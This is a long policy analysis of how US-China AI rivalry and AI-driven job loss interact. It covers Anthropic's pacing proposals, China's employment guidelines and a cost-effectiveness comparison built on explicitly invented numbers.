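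The retention payment leaves the exporter no worse off, since a company takes it only when keeping a person costs no more than automating. The public pays instead, and more than half of the money is wasted on tasks that people would have kept anyway. Companies keep people on 65 per cent of tasks with the payment, and would have kept them on 35 per cent without it.

Wage insurance pays people some or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If a paralegal earning $60,000 can find only a $40,000 job, full insurance would pay $20,000 a year. If all 11 million workers who McKinsey thought might have to change occupation took the same cut at once, it would cost $220 billion a year. The policy does little harm in the rivalry with China, because it hardly slows automation and gives people a reason to move into new work. It is no use against economic obsolescence, when people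 can't find any job with a wage worth topping up.

Income support would work there, and it would ease the trap in which companies destroy their own customers' incomes, because displaced workers could keep spending. In the same example, displaced workers replaced 30 per cent of their lost pay. If support raised that to 65 per cent, the lost sales would halve, and the gap between what companies did and what was best for them as a group would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15, even though companies would automate slightly more. Support might also help relations with China, because people who can pay their rent have less reason to want somebody punished for taking their job. But it would compete with defence for funding, and the people living on it would have to rely on the state not to cut their payments.

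Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everybody a stake in companies. People would own these stakes rather than rely on a government promise, so a government that wanted to take them away would at least have to do so openly. But the accounts take a long time to fill. An account needs $400,000 to provide $20,000 a year at a return of 5 per cent. Norway's oil fund took around three decades to build and still holds less than that for each citizen. Faster growth could fill the accounts sooner, but only for people who already own something when the growth begins.

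Amodei says that governments should readily accept the inefficiencies of job protection, because AI will make the economy so much more productive. This is reasonable for wage insurance. Retention incentives, however, are meant to slow AI adoption by some employers, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of the contest with China, where adoption at home is one of the areas in which America has to win. The programme does not specify which employers should slow down or how much of America's lead would be worth giving up for this.

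He recognizes that one country's policy depends on others'. The coalition of democracies he wants would coordinate its economic support, because unemployment can spread across borders. If its members also agreed on taxes, companies could not escape them by moving from Ohio to Ontario, but China would still be outside the coalition.

### How much time the American lead can buy

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments try to reach agreements with China. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once.

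Amodei put a limit on the slowdown. As Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. Bauschard also quotes Amodei as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. But Amodei does not share the conclusion that nothing else matters, because he thinks America can use its lead to slow down.

The amount of time it buys is easy to work out if China keeps going at the same speed. Call the lead L, in months, and let p be the speed of American progress as a share of its normal speed:

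time until the lead is gone = L ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose America's lead is nine months, which is the measured gap of seven plus the two that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models. If America slows to half speed, it loses half a month of lead every month, and China catches up after 18 months. America makes nine months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains nine extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 36 months and America makes 27 months' worth of progress, so the gain is again nine months. A gentler slowdown therefore spreads the same amount of extra time over a longer period.

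Amodei says an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate, from his November essay, that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. On a simple calculation, the lead provides at most one extra year.

China probably would not keep going at the same speed, however, because so much of its progress comes from copying American models. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Halving the computing power that American companies use for research would shorten their lead by only about three months. These effects could extend the time that America gains to a year or more, although a Chinese company might respond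 by doing more research of its own.

Parrack is more optimistic still, because he thinks America could regain a lead that it gave up by slowing down. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If the Chinese company caught up and the American company then returned to full speed, the American company would gain 0.9 months of lead each month and could rebuild a nine-month lead in ten months. That depends on export controls holding, on China not pooling all its computers in one project, and on the American company noticing in time that its rival had caught up. Estimates of the current lead have ranged from four to 14 months, so a government that planned to give up nine months might have only four.

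Amodei wants to use the time to study models that misbehave, improve security and let the public debate the technology. Those are sensible uses of nine months, but it is very little time for a labour market to adjust. A displaced worker could not finish a two-year course in that time, and Congress might not pass a bill.

Slowing AI research might not slow the displacement of workers. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed while companies continue to put AI to work. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and America has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China has half a unit left, and America has 8.5, 17 times as much, to rent to employers or use in its armed forces. Companies can use the chips they take away from research to replace accountants. The slowdown would postpone machines that can do everything but might speed the spread of machines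 that can do some things.

For that reason, pacing is mainly a safety policy, though it also usefully affects the timing of economic obsolescence. Amodei's proposals for legislation confirm this. He would let the government block a model over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens those risks. He says the power should extend only that far, so the government could not block a model just because it threatened ten million jobs.

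Critics worry about who would control the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is winning it and should not be trusted to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new competitors and leave a cartel. Anthropic's June framework partly answers this by covering only companies that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The concern still matters for jobs, because if machines owned by three companies end up doing most human work, those companies will be easy to find and tax but also very good at lobbying against taxes.

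### The agreements and talks of 2026

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing "automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories came from every leading American AI company and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development but did not ask for a slowdown. The letter is about AI that does AI research, so AI research is the only occupation whose automation it would directly affect, and many of the signatories work in that field.

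Trump refused to slow down, but on 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

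A few days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and President Xi, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, with another exchange due by November. Axios and Reuters reported that the two governments did not fully agree on what to call the arrangement. The channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, because it would let either side quickly explain an accident with a runaway system that the other might mistake for an attack. The arrangement does not limit how fast either country builds or uses AI.

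None of the three, as reported, contains a commitment on employment. The letter is about control of AI research, the accord is about the companies' own safeguards, and the talks are about accidents and security. That is understandable, because governments can agree not to start a war by mistake without agreeing on anything else. But the most visible agreements of the year leave the speed of ordinary automation unchanged.

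Amodei went further on 30 November, in a second part of his essay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his five principles for a law: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on training or releasing models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards. He wants chip controls to continue alongside such a law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules.

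The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a leading model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each new model out of research on its successor for half of that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would cover about 8 per cent of the six months. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. During the waiting period, a company can still sell the model to employers.

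Congress may be more willing to legislate from January, when the Democrats take control, according to the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Anthropic*, 2026). A law would still bind only American companies. Amodei's September essay proposed four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on biological weapons made with AI to a full pause.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that the higher levels could work. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they could not reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre that is training its successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. The article also cites a model of a two-sided race in which the side that is behind slows down when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.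 Amodei spends much more of his essay on chips than on sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Even so, unlike the other policies on the list, an agreed slowdown could delay the most capable machines in both countries for longer than America's lead allows, without either government having to fall behind to protect its people. To protect jobs that today's models can do, it would have to cover the use of AI as well as its development, which nobody in the 2026 talks has proposed.

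| Policy | Effect on the danger from rivalry | Effect on the danger of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Widen the American lead, but may give China a reason to act early | Probably a little faster in America and slower in China |
| Faster data-centre building | Adds modestly to a large American advantage | Makes machine work cheaper, so displacement speeds up |
| Blocking state AI laws | Little gain from blocking safety laws, more from blocking rules on everyday use | Stops states from trying out protections before Congress acts |
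| Automation taxes | Weaken exporters unless other countries join in | Slow displacement and raise money for those it hurts |
| Wage insurance and retention incentives | Insurance does little harm; retention incentives slow adoption | Ease displacement, but fail once few jobs pay a living wage |
| Income support or shared capital | Compete with defence for money, but may reduce hostility to China | Protect living standards, though not necessarily political power |
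| Agreed slowdown | Reduces racing if each side can check on the other | Delays more capable machines, but not the spread of existing ones |

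## How China weighs AI growth against jobs

Any agreement to slow the use of AI would need Beijing's consent, and the Chinese government has strong reasons both to speed up adoption and to slow it. AI and robots could strengthen China's factories and armed forces while its working-age population shrinks. But the Communist Party's hold on power rests partly on what *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) calls performance legitimacy, a tacit bargain in which people accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards and economic opportunity. The government would fail to keep its side of that bargain if AI caused mass unemployment.

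The party also fears strikes and protests. As in Oman, fear of revolt gives rulers a reason to look after people, so Chinese workers have some leverage even without free elections. The Straits Times' *Xi’s AI ambitions collide with China’s fragile employment market* cites Freedom House, an American democracy group, which found that protests over wages had reached their highest level since at least 2023.

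### Robots and jobless graduates

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024 and 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States installed about 38,500, according to Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026). China therefore installed about nine times as many as the United States, or a little over twice as many per person.

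Unemployment looks mild overall but severe among the young. The urban rate was 5.1 per cent in October 2026, against a government target of about 5.5 per cent for the year, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported official rates of 17.2 per cent for people aged 16 to 24 and 3.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 59 in *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The youth rate covers only people in towns and cities who are not students and are either working or looking for work.

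Youth unemployment peaks each summer, when graduates start looking for jobs. *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported a record rate of 18.9 per cent in August 2026. This equalled the rate in August 2025, and the statistics bureau has published this measure monthly only since January 2024.

It is hard to tell how much of this AI has caused. The September rate was only 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026), even though a record 12.7 million students were due to graduate that year. A long property crisis and weak consumer spending had already hurt hiring. Researchers at Peking University analysed more than a million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and found that recruitment fell more in occupations exposed to language models, such as accounting and programming. But those years also included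 the pandemic and the property slump, which may have hit the same occupations.

The Wire China's *Balancing AI Pains and Gains* (2026) reports that China has not had waves of mass layoffs like those at some American companies. It added nearly three million urban jobs in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for its annual target of 12 million. But the World Bank estimates that China gained only about 21 million jobs in the five years from 2020 to 2024, less than half as many as in the previous five. The World Bank subtracts jobs that disappeared and the government's target does not, so the government could meet its target in a year when total employment hardly grew. The numbers are also a poor guide to the quality of the work. One person The Wire China interviewed, a licensed accountant in Beijing, delivered food by motorcycle between job interviews.

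### When officials began to worry

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has asked small groups of influential Chinese policy people to rank seven risks from AI over the coming decade. They ranked job losses sixth in early 2024 and second, almost level with misinformation, in early 2026, he writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. Only about a dozen people took part, and he calls the exercise very unscientific, but official language changed in the same direction. The 2024 version of China's AI safety framework referred vaguely to AI transforming "traditional views on employment". The 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

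Sheehan thinks officials were calm at first because they had seen people adapt to enormous changes. Output per person rose 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people who lost their old work found better work.

Several advisers independently told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had changed officials' minds. The technology company Baidu introduced driverless taxis there in 2024, and in June a local taxi firm published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later one of the cars hit a pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the argument spread across social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering rides and cancelling them at the last minute, but he could find no record of this.

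The authorities then froze Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and new cities for several months, according to Scanlon. This is the best evidence that Beijing will hold back a technology it wants in order to calm people whose jobs are at risk. But Baidu has since expanded the service to at least 22 cities, which suggests Beijing may do so only briefly.

### What the government has done

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its AI Plus plan, which aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI in key sectors by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In the plan, the council also told officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a separate document on AI and employment, which the State Council's General Office published on 23 October. 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026) has the full text.

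The State Council wants AI used first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers. It asks officials to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries. When they review projects in sectors that companies need permission to enter, they are to assess the risk to jobs if the damage could be large. It also encourages companies to try a "buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them move to other work.

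The document sets no minimum length for the buffer period and no penalty for a company that skips it. It also tells local governments to press on with AI Plus. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, thinks it is new for such a senior body to call so clearly for slower adoption, but he finds that the overall position still strongly favours spreading AI.

Officials have also informally warned employers, particularly technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopt AI, according to The Straits Times' *China is planning for AI’s job shock. America isn’t*. An industry representative told Scanlon that the food delivery company Meituan had limited its use of delivery robots because of government pressure to protect its millions of couriers. That is one person's account, and such informal pressure is difficult to verify or measure.

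### The case of Liu

Workers have also won legal protection. A Beijing company replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system, and Liu challenged the dismissal. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a material change in the "objective circumstances" it was based on, so the case depended on whether AI was such a change.

In 2025 an arbitrator decided that adopting AI was not such a change. Sheehan quotes a commentary by the state news agency explaining that the change must be unforeseeable and beyond both sides' control. A flood that destroyed the office might qualify, but a company chooses to adopt AI and must bear the risks of that choice. Before dismissing anyone, the company must try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another position.

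Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model for resolving similar disputes, and courts in Hangzhou have also sided with dismissed technology workers. But the reasoning covers only people whose employer wants to end their contract, not graduates whom a company decides not to hire or couriers with no employment contract. Workers also have to bring a claim, which can be slow and intimidating. Sheehan doubted that many would until a friend told him that such claims are common and often succeed. He guesses that the authorities see the law as a way to slow the transition and gain time.

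### Who pays for protecting jobs

Suppose a company expects a graduate in a junior job to bring in 20,000 yuan more than they cost in their first year, but sees a one-in-four chance that AI will then make the job unnecessary. If dismissing the graduate would cost 100,000 yuan, the expected cost of dismissal is 25,000 yuan, so the company does better by not hiring them. Without that cost, it would have employed them for at least a year.

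The Straits Times' column on AI's job shock warns that protection could therefore divide people with secure jobs from those trying to find one. The danger is greater if AI replaces entry-level work first. In the American payroll data, the employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and other workers grew mostly because firms hired fewer people. If Chinese firms do the same, a rule against dismissal will not prevent most of the displacement and may add to it. China's unemployment is already concentrated among the young, although that was true before the ruling.

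Companies that keep people they do not need also have higher costs and less to invest. In a taxi firm, this mainly makes rides more expensive, but an electronics exporter could lose customers abroad, which would eventually lead to job losses too.

### What Chinese economists propose

Nearly all the economists in Farquharson's survey expect AI to hurt employment in the near term. Consumer spending in China is already weak, and many of them fear that lost wages will reduce sales, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, and that firms will then replace still more workers to save money.

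Cai Fang, perhaps China's best-known labour economist, has the most radical ideas. In February 2026 he argued that AI would match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon and increasingly replace all human jobs. According to Scanlon, he wants more social spending and a study of universal basic income. He also wants subsidies for work that machines would not make much more productive, such as the performing arts, or that people value out of nostalgia, such as bookselling. But at a later conference he called AI's effect on jobs highly uncertain and urged the government to prepare before it arrived, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

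Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, would regulate job displacement that brings no matching benefit to society. That is sensible in principle, but someone would have to decide which job losses qualify. A machine that makes one call centre slightly cheaper to run might not benefit society enough, yet the company could still say it needed the machine to survive.

Paying for support for displaced workers is the larger problem. Some economists propose "skills accounts" for retraining, funded by the state, workers and employers. Others discuss a robot tax on monopoly profits from AI, but worry that it would discourage firms from modernising. Most proposals for funding social security rely on value-added tax, whose revenue would fall as displaced workers spent less. One economist warns that reforming social security could take 10 to 20 years.

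President Xi is another obstacle. He has warned against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", and Sheehan notes that the "safety net" in official commentary consists largely of education. The state promotes retraining for new jobs such as labelling data for AI models, but some people online describe that work as repetitive and badly paid. Better retraining might be enough if AI caused only displacement, but economic obsolescence would require the kind of income support that Xi dislikes, and China has not built the system to pay for it.

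### Whether Beijing wants AGI

In an interview for Douthat's *Why China Isn’t Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that America and China had different goals in AI. He said American companies were betting on AGI, while China cared more about robotics and about getting cheap, efficient models to as many users as possible. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that China's updated robotics strategy directs AI research towards physical uses, which supports his view.

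The difference may not last. Chan himself says China pursues efficiency partly because it cannot buy the best chips, so with more chips its priorities might look more American. He also says some Chinese founders talk about AGI much as Americans do. A senior DeepSeek researcher said in 2025 that a mark of success for AI would be that it "replaces the vast majority of human jobs". The party regulates these companies but does not dictate everything their researchers try to build.

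If Chan is right, a race to AGI is less likely than many Americans think, which makes the rivalry somewhat less dangerous. His account is much less reassuring about jobs, because a government that wants 90 per cent adoption of AI across key sectors by 2030 could displace a great many workers without trying to build AGI.

### Whether a shared fear could slow both countries

Fear of unemployment in both countries makes some restraint more likely, since a government that gives more weight to harm at home has less reason to race. But this shared fear may not lead them to agree to slow down together, because they are considering different kinds of restraint. Each could carry out its own plan in full without doing what the other wants. Amodei wants to slow the development of the most capable models and leave companies free to use existing ones. The Chinese government wants to slow the use of AI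 in certain industries, and its employment guidelines do not mention slowing the development of models.

China can also protect taxi drivers without an agreement, because driverless taxis in Wuhan do little for its military power. An agreement would matter most for chips, factories and advanced models, where Beijing seems least willing to put jobs first. Its current talks with Washington deal with AI accidents and security, not employment.

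Public pressure for a joint slowdown may also be weaker in China than in the United States. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites surveys in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 per cent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. Some of that enthusiasm comes from fear of being left behind, so it could fade if learning to use AI stopped helping people find work. Beijing might then slow automation or censor complaints about it.

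### Whether China will automate anyway

The opposite inference is that China will automate regardless of the effect on jobs, because its population is ageing and it has to compete. The International Federation of Robotics expects China's robot market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, citing a shortage of workers as one reason. Ageing could also reduce the effect of automation on unemployment. China has about 725 million workers. If that number fell by 0.5 per cent a year, the economy could lose about 3.6 million jobs annually without unemployment rising.

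Automation can make up for an ageing workforce only if it takes over the jobs people are leaving. A robot can replace a retiring welder without putting anyone out of work. But if AI takes over junior accounting, the welder's retirement does little to help a graduate who trained as an accountant. This mismatch is how China can have a labour shortage and 17 per cent youth unemployment at the same time. It also makes ageing a much better argument for robots in factories than for AI in offices.

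Competition is harder to escape, because Chinese firms have thin profit margins and each has a reason to automate before its rivals do, even if Washington and Beijing are on good terms. The government can still influence the pace of automation, as it did in Wuhan and as Scanlon thinks it increasingly will. Its record suggests that it will delay automation where job losses are visible and might cause unrest, and allow it where workers are scarce or exports depend on it. Young people who never get a first job are less visible than striking taxi drivers, and so far the government has offered them mainly training.

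## Which risk should get more research and money

Foundations and people choosing a career often compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work already go to it relative to its size. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much progress extra effort would bring. 80,000 Hours multiplies the three in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, so a huge problem can still be a poor choice if nobody can do much about it.

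A formula makes the connection clearer:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The brackets measure scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Ten more people add 10 per cent to a field of 100 but only 0.1 per cent to a field of 10,000. If two problems were equally large and the same percentage increase brought the same progress on each, a newcomer to the smaller field would do 100 times as much good.

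### How the two risks score

There is no reliable estimate of the scale of either risk. Clare's estimate of the chance that a war ruins the long-term future covers a very wide range. For gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours gives no figure and says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

War is much less neglected than economic obsolescence. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare assumes that 250,000 American government employees do work broadly related to great-power war and that 5 per cent of their effort goes to the most important issues, which is equivalent to 12,500 people working full time. Another 10,000 people in think tanks and universities, at the same 5 per cent, add 500. Including other countries could double or triple the total of 13,000. Both 5 per cent figures are guesses, but the field would still be large if they were several times too high.

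The numbers for AI are smaller. 80,000 Hours' guide estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems under human control, with spending of about $1 billion, and that only tens of people work on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. Its profile of gradual disempowerment gives no head count or budget, but names four organisations where somebody might do relevant research.

These comparisons depend on what counts as part of the field. Thousands of labour economists study automation, and American welfare spending is $1.7 trillion a year, according to the guide. But most job programmes are designed for displaced workers who can eventually find another job. Far fewer people probably study what to do if workers no longer can. Clare's estimate similarly falls from 250,000 people to 12,500 when he counts only the work that matters most for preventing a great-power war.

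Neither problem looks easy to solve. Clare guesses that reducing the chance of a great-power war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a catastrophe from biotechnology, by the same amount. Less conflict would reduce about five risks, which makes up for half the disadvantage. He therefore advises people to choose a specific risk unless they would be two or three times more effective at working to prevent war. Scholars disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade and diplomacy make peace more likely, so an adviser who gained influence might still not know what to recommend.

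For gradual disempowerment, the guide says nobody has yet made a convincing proposal to stop competition between nations from pushing human interests aside. The field may be small partly because people do not know what to do in it, which is less encouraging than if they had overlooked it. Still, the paper that named the problem came out only in 2025, so the lack of a convincing proposal is weak evidence that no solution exists.

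### Where 80,000 Hours ranks them

80,000 Hours once called great-power conflict a "potential highest priority area", meaning that more study might move it to the top of its list of problems. It revised the list in June 2025 because it thought AGI might arrive soon. According to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, placed gradual disempowerment among a group of "emerging" challenges, and moved nuclear weapons under great-power conflict.

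The list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January ranked power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second, engineered pandemics third, emerging challenges fourth and great-power conflict fifth. The guide uses the same order but describes the top three as nearly tied, and adds that the right person could do even more good by pioneering an emerging issue such as gradual disempowerment. Fourth place therefore reflects the view that working on such an issue is a risky choice that might suit a few people very well, more than a settled judgement that gradual disempowerment is slightly worse than war.

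The ranking does not settle the comparison between rivalry and obsolescence, partly because it divides the problems differently. Job loss is not listed separately, and the guide suggests that more dramatic effects of AI could arrive well before mass unemployment. Concentration of power, ranked second, covers parts of both risks. The guide's examples include a dictator who no longer needs soldiers and a nation that turns a six-month lead in AI into the equivalent of six years. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than war might therefore find their main concern ranked above great-power conflict.

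80,000 Hours ranks problems by where one more person would do the most good, given what everyone else is doing. It says its list would have to change completely if everybody followed it. So a low ranking doesn't mean the State Department should stop trying to prevent a war.

The order also reflects 80,000 Hours' values and forecasts. It gives great weight to future generations, expects AGI to be transformative, and is willing to back work that may achieve nothing. It says it is "pretty sure" the order is wrong in some ways. Its advice comes largely from a small circle that includes Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, and Forethought, a research group in Oxford. Both are among the four organisations it suggests for research on gradual disempowerment. The people in this circle may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who did not work together.

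### The case for settling the rivalry first

One argument for putting the rivalry first is that war or defeat could come within a few years, while most people will probably have paid work for longer than that. A free country at peace could tax machines and share out the income even if it started late, but a country that had lost a war or had to accept another government's terms might not have that choice.

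The timing is plausible but not certain. Some of the most worrying periods for Taiwan begin in 2028, also the earliest year in Hinton's range for AGI. People could lose political power before most of them lose their jobs if governments automated the police and army early. Falling pay among experienced workers, or security forces that needed far fewer people, would weaken the case for waiting.

The claim that a free society could fix obsolescence later has some support. The 80,000 Hours profile of gradual disempowerment considers the objection that advanced AI will help people solve the problem if they avoid AI's other dangers. But the people who controlled the income could ignore good advice on how to share it. There would be more reason to wait if a legislature that depended on AI companies for revenue could still tax them against their wishes.

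It is harder to believe that anyone can settle the rivalry on schedule. The Cold War lasted more than 40 years. If the rivalry with China lasted until 2060, governments that waited for it to end would not start work on obsolescence until 17 years after the last date in Hinton's range.

Settling the rivalry could also mean either agreeing with China to slow down, which might reduce both risks, or trying to win by automating faster, which would bring obsolescence closer while postponing any work on that risk. A good argument for negotiating with China therefore doesn't necessarily support racing it.

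### The case for acting on obsolescence first

People can protect themselves most easily while employers, tax offices and armies still need them. If their leverage is going to shrink, they should secure a share of the income from machines before they depend on it, even if war is the more immediate danger. They may get little warning, because the early stages could feel good for most people.

This argument holds only if the leverage falls early enough to matter. Evidence from the oil states gives it only mixed support. Researchers could get better evidence from countries where machines supplied a growing share of revenue, by tracking whether spending on schools and health fell and whether strikes and elections still changed what the government did.

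Protections adopted early also have to last. A parliament can pass a law in 2027 that promises everyone an income, and a later one can repeal it in 2040, when the recipients are too weak to object. Historians could study which earlier gains survived among groups that lost their economic importance, such as coal miners.

It is also hard to know what to do now. Income support is a familiar policy, but it would not necessarily preserve people's political power. If nobody knows how to preserve that power, the early work is research, which is much cheaper than a new welfare state.

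Some early measures to protect workers would also weaken a country against its rival, but wage insurance or a trial of capital accounts in one state would do little harm. Such trials would provide more evidence about the trade-off than general claims that America can or cannot protect its workers while competing with China.

A foundation can fund work on both risks at once, so the order in which both arguments place them matters mostly for things that are hard to divide, such as a president's attention or time in Congress. Research also has to start years before its results are needed. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016, and it says many of the people it advised before 2020 now lead teams working on AI risk. Someone who begins studying obsolescence in 2026 might be most useful in the early 2030s, so starting now could make sense even if the problem becomes urgent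 only then.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose we measure harm in points, and 100 points would make a year worthless to everybody alive. The good that extra money does is then:

harm avoided = probability × points per year × years of harm × share of the risk removed

In the table below, "rivalry" means war or domination. "Obsolescence" means that most people lose both their paid work and the power to improve their position. All the inputs are invented.

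| | Rivalry | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 20% |
| Harm per year | 30 points | 10 points |
| Years of harm | 10 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 60 points | 100 points |
| Share of the risk that an extra $1 billion removes | 1% | 2% |
| Harm avoided | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |

With these numbers, the same money does more than three times as much good against obsolescence as against war. War does more harm each year, but obsolescence lasts longer, and work on it is a smaller field, where extra money achieves more. The next table changes one input at a time.

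| Change | Rivalry | Obsolescence | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or domination is twice as likely | 1.2 | 2.0 | Obsolescence |
| War or domination does twice the harm per year | 1.2 | 2.0 | Obsolescence |
| Harm from rivalry lasts 50 years | 3.0 | 2.0 | Rivalry |
| An extra $1 billion removes 4% of the danger from rivalry | 2.4 | 2.0 | Rivalry |
| Obsolescence has a 5% chance | 0.6 | 0.5 | Rivalry |
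| Obsolescence does half the harm per year | 0.6 | 1.0 | Obsolescence |
| A government repairs obsolescence after 10 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | Rivalry |
| An extra $1 billion removes 0.5% of the danger from obsolescence | 0.6 | 0.5 | Rivalry |

Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, the ranking reverses if any one of them changes by a factor of more than about 3.3 in the right direction. Some inputs could more plausibly be that far out than others. The chance of war or domination would have to rise from 20 to 67 per cent, which is higher than any forecast of a war between America and China discussed earlier. The yearly harm from rivalry would have to reach 100 points, the worst possible. But domination could easily last 33 years instead of ten, and the estimated effect of an extra $1 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten in either field.

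So evidence about how permanent the harm from each risk would be, and what extra effort would achieve, would help more in ranking the two than a better forecast of war over Taiwan. People argue much more about the probabilities, perhaps because it is easier to ask forecasters about them.

The same numbers can help decide whether to pay for a study first. Suppose $1 billion spent on obsolescence has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding 2.0 points of harm and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Spending it all immediately would avoid 1.0 point on average. Suppose also that a $50 million study could show whether the remedies work. The remaining $950 million would avoid 1.9 points if they did, and would go to rivalry and avoid 0.57 if they did not. The average is about 1.2 points, so the study is worth its cost. Few real studies would give such a clear answer, but even a less reliable one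 could be worthwhile when so little is known. This is a good reason to spend tens of millions on research into obsolescence before spending billions on a particular remedy.

### Why the two risks do not simply add up

If each risk has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 40 per cent only if they can never happen together, 36 per cent if they are unrelated, and 20 per cent if they always happen together.

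Assigning blame to each risk raises a similar problem, because the same harm can be counted twice. In the example, expected harm is 60 points from rivalry and 100 from obsolescence, or 160 in all. Suppose half of the danger of obsolescence exists only because rivalry stops governments from slowing automation. Ending the rivalry would then avoid its own 60 points and 50 of the points from obsolescence, or 110. Preventing obsolescence would avoid 100. Together these figures come to 210, which exceeds the total of 160 because both include the same 50 points.

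Reducing rivalry is more valuable if rivalry causes some of the obsolescence. If $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the rivalry and everything it causes, it avoids 1.1 points instead of 0.6. Even if rivalry caused all the obsolescence, the money would avoid only 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 from working on obsolescence directly, so a strong causal link is not enough by itself to put rivalry first.

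The link can also make spending on rivalry harmful. Suppose a programme to win the race reduced the danger from rivalry by 1 per cent, avoiding 0.6 points of expected harm, but sped up automation enough to raise the chance of obsolescence from 20 to 20.2 per cent. That rise would add 1.0 point, so the programme would do more harm than good. A budget labelled "China" could include both this programme and negotiations to slow the race, so a funder should compare individual projects as well as the two risks.

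### What the public would choose

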